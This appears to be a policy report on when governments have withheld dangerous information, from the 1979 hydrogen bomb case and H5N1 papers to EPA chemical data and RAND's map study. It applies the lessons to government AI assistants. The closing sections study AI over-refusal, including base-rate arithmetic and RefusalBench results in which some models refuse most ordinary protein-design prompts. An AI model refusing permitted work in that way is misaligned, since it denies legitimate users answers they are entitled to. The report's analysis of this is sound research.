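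Bloomfield and colleagues suggest software that flags users who combine datasets in unusual ways. That could work inside a managed system, where every user has an account, but it cannot track people who download open files anonymously. To stop them from combining files that are harmless on their own, the agency would have to restrict at least one of those files, and residents may need that file to check whether their water is safe.

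Restricting the dataset therefore suits pathogen data better than infrastructure data. The most worrying facts about viruses tend to be in particular datasets that a laboratory creates at a known time, so someone can review them before release. Clues to a water system's weaknesses may be spread across many useful files, so an agency that wants to keep those files open has to limit what its assistant will combine from them.

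## What happened when dangerous research was withheld from publication

Proposals to restrict data at the source assume that somebody has the power to withhold information and that doing so reduces the danger. Past disputes over research offer evidence on both points. Most concerned unpublished findings. The main exception came in 1979, when the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author said he had pieced together from public sources.

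### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. He spent about six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works, partly by visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees with official permission. The Progressive, the magazine that commissioned him, wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons gave the public a false sense of security.

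In February 1979 the editors sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The editors declined, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. The act forbids anyone to disclose data on the design of nuclear weapons if they have reason to believe that disclosure will injure the United States or benefit another country. It makes no exception for a writer who works out the design without seeing any secret documents.

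In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He found that Morland's article contained important concepts that were not public. Other parts had appeared in scattered sources, but no earlier publication had described the hydrogen bomb so fully or accurately. Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts mattered and asking the right questions. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys."

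That is an argument about uplift, and partly about the mosaic effect. Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but somebody could later correct that error, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war. As in the comparison of expected harms, a terrible enough outcome can outweigh a lot of doubt about its likelihood.

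After an offer of mediation failed, Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages. The ban lasted about six months, during which the secret leaked from several sources. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with details of weapon design on the shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake, and Warren ruled that this did not put it in the public domain. Scientists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that the government's court papers had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right. The department classified their letter, but a student newspaper printed it.

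In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out his own design. The government dropped its case, and the appeals court lifted the ban, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Morland's article appeared in November. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

Even with a specific statute and a court order, the government delayed publication of Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb by only half a year. By suing, it also revealed that he was on the right track. A chatbot's refusal could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, suggesting to a persistent user that a line of questioning is worth pursuing elsewhere.

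### Why classification became the main control

By the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The resulting National Academies report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report. It concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of American technology, but that universities and open publication had contributed little to this.

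Corson's panel thought that most university research should be either open or classified. It accepted restrictions short of classification for a narrow grey area, provided that several conditions were met. One was that the United States was the only source of the information, or that any friendly countries with the same information controlled it as well as the United States did. A similar question arises in today's debate over AI assistants, which is whether people could already find the information without one.

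The Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive known as NSDD-189, covers federally funded *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the products of this research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Otherwise, nobody may restrict the research or its publication unless a statute allows it.

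Universities welcomed the directive, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that it contained a loophole. Export law, for example, lets the government restrict research without classifying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that export controls normally exempt fundamental research. But a project loses the exemption if its funder insists on reviewing papers for security before publication. The university might then need a licence to let its own foreign researchers take part in the project, even if the funder was worried about only one paper.

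Under NSDD-189, officials who want to withhold dangerous research must classify it or find a statute that lets them, much as they must with records since *Milner*. Classification works for weapons laboratories, where the people who need the results already have clearances, but it works badly for infectious disease research, where hospital laboratories and foreign health ministries also need the results.

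### Mousepox, milk and the 1918 virus

Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia were trying to control mouse plagues by making the animals infertile when they accidentally found that an altered mousepox virus could overcome vaccination. Readers feared that a similar change might defeat the smallpox vaccine in people. Nobody stopped the researchers from publishing, and the full paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in 2001, before most of the public argument about it.

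Rules that list dangerous organisms would have had trouble catching this work, which began as pest control, used an animal virus and produced a result nobody expected. The Congressional Research Service doubted that even the 2012 federal policy, which singled out 15 pathogens and toxins, would have identified it. An official who tried to classify datasets by topic would have the same difficulty.

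Starting in 2003, many journal editors voluntarily agreed to screen submissions for weapons potential and to reject some if necessary. The government was considering its own rules at the time. In 2004 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises on legitimate research that others could misuse but has no legal power to stop a publication. The board has 25 voting members, including microbiologists, lawyers and security specialists, and non-voting officials from 15 federal bodies, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

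In 2005 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. The paper modelled how botulinum toxin might spread through the milk supply and which safeguards would help most. The journal held it for about four weeks while the academy's leaders met officials, then published it in full.

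Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision to publish, arguing that the information an attacker would need was already easy to find online, while the analysis could help people protect the milk supply. Wein and Liu had gathered facts from many places and added expert analysis, which is roughly what an assistant would do with the documents about the water treatment works. Nobody measured whether their analysis gave an attacker more help than the scattered facts did.

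Later that year, scientists at the CDC and other institutions reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Another team completed the virus's genetic sequence. Most of it was already public because researchers had been releasing it gene by gene since the late 1990s. HHS sent both papers to the new board shortly before publication. The board concluded that the scientists should communicate the work openly, and the papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* that October. The sequence went into GenBank, the public database that NIH runs.

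Critics, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, said the government had published the design of a weapon of mass destruction. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, based his reply on NSDD-189. He argued that officials should classify a paper if they thought it was too dangerous to publish, because "sensitive" was not a legal category.

Of these disputes, this one involves the material most like an agency dataset. Federal scientists did much of the work, a federal board reviewed it, and GenBank, a federal database, still provides the sequence to anyone. An assistant connected to GenBank could retrieve it today, but the board was judging what readers in 2005 could do with it.

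### The board asks for redaction

The board faced a much harder case in 2011. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic. With NIH funding, their teams each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

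The main finding soon became public. Fouchier told an influenza conference that the experiment had worked and called this "very bad news," according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. A redaction could therefore hide the teams' methods, but not the fact that the experiment was possible.

NIH had not recognised how sensitive the results were until the manuscripts reached the journals. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts that the board had proposed a way to screen such research in 2007 but had received no official response from two successive administrations. Ehrlich (2014), a retired Arizona judge who served on the board, writes in *H5N1* that the review began when the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to HHS, which then asked the board for advice.

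The board recommended unanimously that the journals publish the general conclusions of both papers but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called this an unprecedented recommendation for the life sciences. They wanted health officials to know about the danger without giving anyone instructions. HHS agreed and passed the advice on to the journals, but the NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the recommendations as "non-binding." HHS had paid for the research but had no authority over the journals, one of which was British. Both journals still chose to delay publishing the papers.

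### Nobody finds a way to share the full text

The editors would consider leaving out the details only if scientists and health officials with a legitimate need could still get them, according to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The board also wanted this access, and the government promised to create a secure system for it.

The plan to share the withheld H5N1 details only with people who qualified ran into practical problems at once. Somebody had to decide who qualified, then and in future, and somebody had to store the text and control access to it. There was no obvious penalty for a scientist who passed the details to a colleague or built on them in a later paper. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported that many of the people who needed the information worked in countries where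 H5N1 was circulating, and that US and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information hindered sharing it with them.

Secrecy also threatened an international agreement. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, World Health Organization (WHO) member states had adopted a framework under which countries supply samples of potential pandemic viruses and in return share in the benefits of the research. Countries might stop supplying samples if the US government withheld the results.

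By March 2012 the government had still not found a workable system, and HHS eventually rejected the idea as infeasible for these two papers. The editors of *Nature* decided never again to consider redacting key details or limiting a paper to selected readers. The editors of *Science* still favored an international system for sharing such details with people who needed to know them.

This is a limited warning for anyone who proposes trusted access. Officials were trying to invent a worldwide system in a few months, for two papers that were already finished. Under the biosecurity data levels scheme, scientists would assign levels before collecting any data. That would remove the worst of the time pressure, but not the problem of vetting people in other countries.

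### The votes are reversed

In February 2012 the WHO brought a small group of influenza and public health experts to Geneva. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), they agreed that research on how H5N1 spreads should continue because the virus remained an important pandemic risk. They preferred to delay both papers, explain the work to the public, and then publish in full, rather than publish redacted versions quickly. Influenza specialists dominated the meeting, and Fouchier and Kawaoka took part, so its conclusion was not an independent security assessment.

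The authors revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March, where it heard new unpublished findings about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, subject to some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded that the revised papers would not soon enable anyone to misuse the research. The altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, the combination many people had feared. The majority also thought that the findings could improve surveillance and that withholding them might damage international cooperation. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They doubted it would improve surveillance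 much in the near future, because existing monitoring was too poor to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been "one-sided," CTV News reported. He pointed out that members heard about the papers' value for surveillance but received no briefing on how well surveillance worked. Ehrlich was troubled by a conflict of interest, because the director of the institute that had funded the research took part in the board's debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich also thought the secrecy around the review had let leaks and errors spread while members could not respond.

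The board did not say how much it changed its mind because the papers seemed safer than it had thought, and how much because redaction had become impractical. In December it had expected officials to create a way for a limited group to read the details. By March no such option existed, and members had to choose between full publication and withholding the details from everyone. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the first vote had overestimated the danger.

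The board later admitted that such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments." In November 2012 it listed four signs that influenza research might need restricted communication: the work produces a more dangerous virus, the threat is near, countermeasures are inadequate, and someone could misuse the results with little further information or expertise. An AI assistant is most relevant to the last sign, because it could supply some of the information and expertise that a person lacks.

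### The Dutch export licence

American officials had asked the journals to withhold the details, but the Dutch government had a law it could enforce. It told Fouchier that sending the revised manuscript to *Science* would count as exporting sensitive technology, which required a licence under European rules. Fouchier objected but applied, and received the licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the board's first recommendation had delayed them by roughly four and six months, respectively.

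Erasmus went to court to establish that scientists did not need permission to publish. The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch court held that the exemptions did not apply, partly because the work had a practical goal. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 but did not decide whether the government had been right to require a licence, because Fouchier had already received one.

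Export law let the Dutch government control research without classifying it, which American officials could not do. But Dutch officials used this power on a paper they were prepared to approve for publication, so nobody learned whether they could have enforced a refusal. A refusal also would not have affected Kawaoka's paper.

### How the government responded

In January 2012 the authors and dozens of colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended it several times and ended it after a year. American agencies agreed to observe the pause in their own research and funding.

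The government also began checking research earlier. The day before the board's March meeting, it issued a policy requiring agencies to review the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. NIH examined 785 projects that used one of them and found that 10 were dual-use research of concern, its term for work that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Seven of the 10 involved influenza.

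*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) follows the policy through several revisions. In 2013, HHS began requiring higher-level review before funding experiments like Fouchier's. After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and the NSABB helped design the replacement rules in 2016. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) record a discussion of research oversight. A broader policy followed in May 2024, and a year later the president ordered officials to revise or replace it.

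These policies mostly control whether the government funds an experiment, and contain much less about who may read the results. Epstein points out that even the 2024 version covered only government-funded research.

### The botulinum sequence and the horsepox paper

In 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They consulted federal agencies and published the discovery, but left the gene sequence out of both the paper and the GenBank database until somebody had developed a treatment. News reports described this as the first time scientists had kept a sequence out of the database for security reasons.

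Withholding the sequence worked for about a year because Barash and Arnon controlled both the bacterial strain and the data. By late 2014, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration had deposited the sequence. In 2015 CDC scientists reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. Barash and Arnon had acted cautiously on the evidence they had, but their main reason for secrecy was wrong. Other laboratories might have discovered this sooner with access to the sequence.

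Nobody had the authority to withhold the horsepox research. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with funding from Tonix, an American drug company that wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. The American policies did not apply because the money was private and the laboratory was in Canada. Evans told a WHO committee about the work in 2016, and the press reported it the following summer.

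*PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after a journal committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Evans argued that experts already knew such a synthesis was possible. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, thought the vaccine was a poor justification because modern alternatives already existed. He also thought the paper made it easier for others to recreate smallpox. They disagreed about how much the paper would help someone do that, and neither had a measurement to settle it.

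### Comparing the outcomes

| Dispute | Who objected, and with what authority | What they held back | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Department of Energy, with a court order under the Atomic Energy Act | The technical passages | About six months | Others published similar information, and the government dropped the case |
| Mousepox, 2001 | Outside critics, with no authority | Nothing | No delay | Full publication |
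| Botulinum toxin in milk, 2005 | HHS, by request | The whole paper | About four weeks | Full publication |
| 1918 influenza, 2005 | Outside critics, after an advisory review at HHS's request | Nothing | No significant delay | Full publication, with the sequence in GenBank |
| H5N1, 2011–2012 | HHS, by request on the board's advice; the Dutch government, under export law | The methods and other details | About four and six months | Full publication of revised papers |
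| Botulinum sequence, 2013 | The authors, by their own choice | The gene sequence | About a year | Release of the sequence; an existing antitoxin worked |
| Horsepox, 2018 | Outside critics, with no authority | Nothing | No official delay | Full publication |

Governments could compel someone to withhold information only when a statute covered it. Otherwise they depended on authors and editors, who usually listened and delayed publication, though never for much more than a year. A short delay can still be worthwhile if somebody uses it to develop a treatment or fix a weakness, but in these cases people spent most of the time arguing about publication.

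The table probably makes withholding look less effective than it is, because disputes become famous when the information comes out. Scientists who quietly abandon a project, or agencies that classify it at the start, leave little for historians to find.

The lack of a known disaster is also only weak evidence that publication was safe. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to any of these seven publications, but if each had carried a 10% chance of leading to one, the chance of no attacks would still have been 48%. A risk of causing a pandemic would be unacceptable even if it were far below 10%.

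### New findings, public facts and assistants

Five of the seven disputes were mainly about new findings. While only a few people have a new finding, they can delay its release, as Barash and Arnon did. An agency can do the same with a dataset it has not yet posted. The H5N1 dispute suggests that the agency should decide whether to release the data before sharing it with anyone, and should have a working access system ready if it plans to give only some people access.

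Information that is already public is much harder to control. Morland and Hansen independently reached similar designs, and the government could not silence everyone who might do the same. Agencies that have removed datasets after releasing them have faced a similar problem. An agency has even less control if only its own assistant refuses to provide the information.

That does not settle whether the assistant should answer. The government wanted to keep Morland's information secret, so it lost once Hansen's letter appeared. An agency that restricts its assistant may accept that the information is public and want only to avoid helping someone use it. None of these disputes tested whether a refusal would achieve that, because a journal article or textbook cannot adapt its help to the reader as an assistant can.

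They also provide no figures on over-refusal. The board considered two manuscripts over several months, with their authors available to correct misunderstandings, and still split 12 to 6. An assistant has to sort large numbers of requests in seconds, usually without knowing who is asking. Fouchier and Kawaoka could also revise their papers and argue for publication, whereas an assistant's users usually have no such recourse.

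## What happened when agencies withdrew published data

On 5 October 2001, less than a month after the September 11 attacks, the US Geological Survey (USGS) asked for the destruction of a disc it had published two years earlier. Alexander, Smith and colleagues had compiled the disc, *Source-area characteristics of large public surface-water supplies in the conterminous United States* (1999), to help people assess the rivers and lakes that supply drinking water.

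The Government Printing Office (now the Government Publishing Office) sends federal publications to a network of libraries for public use. Its superintendent of documents wrote to the 335 libraries that had chosen the disc and asked them to destroy it. According to the office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002), the libraries' copies remained federal property, and the superintendent had no legal power to refuse an agency's request. The office had recalled only 20 of the 230,019 titles it had distributed since fiscal year 1995, usually because they contained mistakes or were out of date.

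The recall did not cover copies that people had obtained outside the library programme. The survey did not treat the contents as secret, but in effect it replaced open access with an improvised form of trusted access. The Badger Herald (2002) reported that the survey would still supply the information to anyone who could prove a legitimate need, and that it hoped to reissue the disc.

Other agencies took maps and databases off their websites or put them behind passwords. Officials decided this in a hurry and with little guidance from above. Congress had been more deliberate two years earlier, when it restricted information about accidents at chemical plants.

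### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

About 11,500 American facilities, including refineries, water treatment works and farm suppliers, hold enough of certain dangerous chemicals that they must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention*. In one part of the plan, the facility estimates how far away a toxic cloud or an explosion could cause serious harm. The area within that distance, a circle centred on the facility, is called the *vulnerable zone*. This information is useful to people who live inside the circle, but also to anyone choosing a target to attack.

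The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security, and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of 1999 directed the president to regulate how the government distributes these scenarios. The resulting rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), is still in force and gives the public several kinds of access.

| Route | What a person can learn | Conditions |
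|---|---|---|
| Federal reading room, for facilities anywhere in the country | The full scenarios, on paper | Photo identification, a signature, no mechanical copying and at most 10 facilities a month |
| Federal reading room, for facilities that affect the area where the person lives or works | The same | Proof of where the person lives or works, a signature and no mechanical copying, but no monthly limit |
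| EPA's online database | Ten technical details, such as the wind speed that the facility assumed | None, but the details do not include how far the cloud would travel |
| Online address indicator | Whether an address might lie in a vulnerable zone | None |
| Local emergency planning committee | The full scenarios for its area, on paper | The committee decides whether to offer this, and need not check identification |

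Officials may not give the public a state or national ranking of facilities based on the scenarios, and breaking this rule can be a crime. Local officials may still tell residents what the scenarios predict, as long as they do not hand over the original sections of the plan or EPA's database. The ban on rankings also covers approved researchers but not ordinary readers, so someone who took notes in a reading room could apparently compile a ranking from those notes.

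### Friction instead of secrecy

These limits make the information harder to get without denying it to anyone. At 10 facilities a month, one person would need almost 96 years to read the scenarios for all 11,500, and a group of 20 would need nearly five years. The monthly limit therefore makes it hard to compare plants across the country, but it does little to stop someone who has already chosen a plant and can read its file in one visit. Readers must also show identification, which may put off people who do not want to leave a record.

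The restrictions also make access harder for honest readers. The government set up 55 reading rooms, according to a 2025 EPA notice reproduced by FR Tracker, so many people live far from one. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* reports that the agency estimates the scheme's paperwork at about 385 respondents and 610 hours a year. If most of those respondents are readers, hardly anyone uses the rooms, either because few people care or because the trip is too much trouble. The estimate doesn't show whether the limits have deterred an attack.

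An agency assistant with an equivalent limit might answer freely about facilities near the user's home and, after an identity check, discuss up to 10 others a month. It would decline to rank facilities nationwide, and it would tell the user about the limit instead of claiming that the data did not exist. Unlike a blanket refusal, this would leave residents with the answers they are most likely to need. EPA's address indicator already does something similar on a small scale by answering one narrow question from data that the agency will not put online in full.

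However, a chatbot would restrict information less effectively than a reading room, because anyone can copy its replies and one person can open several accounts more easily than they can get several photo IDs. The monthly limit also works only because the full scenarios are not online, so it would achieve little for the arsenic table, which anyone can download.

The limit makes more sense for information scattered across many documents, like those on the water treatment works. A monthly cap on such compilations would leave every document open, but the work of gathering the facts would still be a partial barrier.

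### The online tool that EPA removed

The worst-case scenarios are only part of a risk management plan. On 1 March 2024, EPA introduced an online tool that let people look up essential information about facilities in the programme, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). EPA also issued a rule in 2024 that would, among other things, require facilities to give people information on request.

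The new administration soon challenged both. In March 2025 EPA announced it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, argued that the rule made chemical facilities more vulnerable to attack. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied in Grist's *EPA Poised to Roll Back Rule* that the online tool contained no sensitive information.

EPA took the chemical disaster tracking tool offline late on Friday 18 April 2025 and said only that it was "re-evaluating" it. The Lever's *The Government’s Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) reported that industry lobbyists had demanded the removal. One environmental health group told The Lever that its staff had used the data that morning. Removing the tool this way was poor practice, whatever the merits of the security argument, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires notice.

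In February 2026, EPA proposed to stop requiring facilities to answer residents' requests. EPA would instead publish limited information through the tool it had removed. The agency therefore seems to consider at least basic facts about chemical hazards safe enough to put online. Residents would no longer have to ask a plant's owner for information, but they would get only what EPA chose to include.

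The public comments mostly repeated the earlier disagreement. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research group, argued that too much transparency could help terrorists and hostile states choose targets. EDGI (2026), which monitors federal environmental data, argued that communities, workers and emergency crews need the information to stay safe. It added that removing the tool had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal.

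EPA had not finished the rule by 12 November 2026, when The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026) described it as a proposal. The reading rooms and the address indicator remain because they are based on the 1999 law. The online tool had no such protection, so EPA could remove it in an evening.

### RAND counts the dangerous maps

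The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the military and intelligence services, commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to study whether public data like these would help an attacker. The USGS was the agency's partner in the study. For *Mapping the Risks* (2004), RAND searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices and programmes that published geospatial information, which describes places on the Earth. It then picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about sites such as dams, power stations and military bases.

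RAND's mapping experts first reviewed the datasets without advice on what attackers need, and thought that 493 of them (78%) might contain something useful. The team then reviewed the datasets again with targeting specialists, who had worked out what information different kinds of attack would require. They rated a dataset "high" if an attacker could not proceed without it and "medium" if it could help but was not necessary. No datasets rated high, and 36 (5.7%) rated medium.

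For the last test, uniqueness, the team looked for the same information in other places, such as commercial maps, phone books, local government websites and the view from a public road. Only four datasets, or 0.6%, were both potentially useful and hard to replace.

Agencies had already withdrawn those four or put them behind passwords. They had also withdrawn 35 others, about nine in ten of the removals that RAND identified, and none of these scored medium or high when RAND combined usefulness with uniqueness. RAND acknowledged that these removals might have been prudent just after the attacks, but urged agencies to reconsider them.

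Moulton (2004), in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, read the study as proof that the removals had been unnecessary. RAND, which had examined a sample and relied on its experts' judgement, was more careful and wrote that it could not rule out that federal data gave attackers some special benefit. It also made an exception for data that reveal little-known weak points, such as a bottleneck in a power grid.

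The drop from 78% to 6% is the most useful result for guardrail designers. People who knew maps well but had not considered an attacker's needs flagged almost 14 times as many datasets as the full team. A filter triggered by alarming words is likely to flag too much in the same way.

RAND's figures are less useful for judging what an assistant adds, because the study left out new information that somebody might create by combining sources, which is the main worry about assistants. About 40% of the 70 datasets with low or medium significance were *analytic tools*, websites that let users compare sites or combine several kinds of data. RAND thought such tools might help an attacker choose a target, although people could reproduce most of them with simple analysis. An assistant can do that kind of analysis on almost any dataset, so the 0.6% figure probably understates the share of sensitive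 answers an assistant could produce today.

### A procedure for deciding what to restrict

Agencies still needed a consistent way to make these decisions. The Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping across the US government, supplied one a year later. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) built on RAND's tests and on a decision tree from the states. An official works through up to 14 steps:

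1. **Origin (steps 1 and 2).** Did your organisation create the data? If not, follow the instructions that came with them. If there were none, you may presume that no restrictions apply.
2. **Records (step 3).** Document each decision and the reasons for it.
3. **Usefulness (step 4).** Would the data help somebody choose a target or plan an attack? If not, stop, because a restriction is not justified.
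4. **Uniqueness (step 5).** Is the sensitive information hard to observe and missing from open sources? If not, stop.
5. **Public benefit (step 6).** Do the security costs of publishing outweigh the benefits to society? If not, stop.
6. **Alteration (steps 8 to 10).** Could you remove or blur the sensitive part and still serve the public? If so, and if you have the authority, change the data and test them again from step 4.
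7. **Restriction (steps 11 to 14).** If alteration will not work, do you have legal authority to limit access, or can a senior official grant it? If so, choose limits that match the risk. If not, you may not restrict the data.

Data that fail any of the three tests in steps 4 to 6 stop at step 7. The committee wanted officials to consult security experts but warned that they tend to overestimate the risk and overlook other sources. It also told agencies not to put disinformation into their data.

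### An oil platform off California

One of RAND's case studies is a good test of the procedure. The Minerals Management Service, a federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, posted a map of an oil platform called Houchin, which stands in 163 feet of water 4.1 miles off the California coast. The map showed the platform's position and its pipelines to the shore.

The service created the map, so it makes the decision itself. It opens a record, and at step 4 the official asks whether the map would help an attacker. The committee does not count a facility's existence, location or general layout as sensitive, so the official answers no and the map stays public.

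A more nervous official might worry about the pipelines and answer yes. At step 5, that official would find that a commercial nautical chart and a county map showed much the same thing. RAND also found a scuba magazine's article on diving conditions around the platform, a geology group's photographs of it and an episode of *The X-Files* set on it. Because the information is not unique, the official would stop there. If the process had reached step 6, the public benefit would have been easy to identify, because boaters need to know where the platform is to avoid hitting it.

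Now suppose the service plans to add a column of crew shift-change times to the data. Step 4 of the guidelines lists shift changes as a possible concern. If nobody else publishes the times and boaters have no use for them, the column also passes steps 5 and 6. The official can then delete the column at step 10, note the deletion and publish the rest, without having to take down the map.

### Which steps work for an assistant's answer

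Several of these steps would also work for AI assistants. The presumption at step 2 would help with vendors' refusals. If a geological survey publishes its arsenic table without restrictions, neither the vendor nor its filter should add any. Written reasons would give users something to challenge, and the usefulness test would identify many unnecessary refusals.

Altering information may be the approach that transfers best to AI assistants. If an answer could reveal a plant's weak point, an assistant might describe the plant in general terms, say that it has left out some details, and link to the public documents. This is more helpful than a refusal. The ban on disinformation would still rule out deliberately wrong answers.

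The uniqueness test fails when an assistant works only from public documents, because every fact in its answer is available elsewhere and step 5 would always favour answering. That is the right result for the arsenic table, but for the water treatment works it doesn't account for the labour of finding and combining the documents. An agency would have to ask about uplift instead.

The committee noted that *derived data*, which people create by combining or querying datasets, present "special challenges" and may or may not be sensitive. It advised assessing the new dataset and consulting whoever created any sensitive sources. Many of an assistant's answers are derived data by that definition, but if all the sources are public, there may be no owner with a concern to raise.

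The test of legal authority would also constrain agencies much less. An official at step 11 needs a legal basis to restrict a dataset, but an agency probably doesn't need one to have its chatbot decline a question while the file stays online. An agency could still choose to require a named official to approve each kind of refusal.

The guidelines are also written for an official who has a finished dataset to examine. An assistant produces its answers only when somebody asks, and nobody could take each one through 14 steps. The agency would have to assess kinds of questions in advance, such as requests to rank chemical plants by how many people an accident could harm. The assistant would then have to recognise such requests in any wording and distinguish them from a resident's question about a nearby plant.

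## How accurately models refuse dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones

An agency that sets rules for different kinds of questions relies on a model or a filter to apply them. Either can refuse a request it should have answered (over-refusal) or answer one it should have refused (a missed danger).

A chatbot's overall refusal rate does not show whether it refuses dangerous questions or harmless ones. Suppose testers ask two chatbots the same 100 questions, ten of them dangerous, and each refuses ten, a refusal rate of 10%. One may have refused the ten dangerous questions, while the other refused ten harmless ones and answered all the dangerous ones. Testers therefore need to measure refusal rates separately for ordinary and dangerous questions.

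Most of the detailed evidence comes from biology, where three teams published tests of this kind in 2026.

### When dangerous requests are rare

When dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter refuses will come from legitimate users. In an invented example, a health agency's public chatbot receives 100,000 questions about pathogens a year, ten of them from people who mean harm. The filter refuses nine of those ten and wrongly refuses 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000. More than 99% of the roughly 1,009 refused questions therefore come from legitimate users.

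| Ordinary questions wrongly refused | Legitimate refusals a year | Dangerous requests caught | Share of refusals that fall on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | 9 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 53% |

Most refusals would be correct only if the filter wrongly refused fewer than about one in 11,000 ordinary questions.

The agency may still be right to keep the filter, because withholding came out ahead in the earlier comparison of expected harms, even though the agency refused 20,000 legitimate users to stop about two people. But reducing wrong refusals would help users most. A perfect catch rate would stop one more dangerous request a year, while halving the 1% rate of wrong refusals would spare 500 people. The agency also shouldn't treat refused users as suspects, because in this example fewer than one in 100 of them would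 have made a dangerous request.

### The same task with different proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 prompts in 47 sets of three to separate the two errors. Each set covers one kind of protein-design work, such as making a protein that binds tightly to a target, and each prompt in the set has a different target. The *benign* version uses a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The *borderline* version uses a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The *dual-use* version uses a toxin, or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls.

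The team gave each prompt to 19 models five times, with a short system prompt describing the model as a helpful research assistant. Other models then classified each reply as a refusal or not. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

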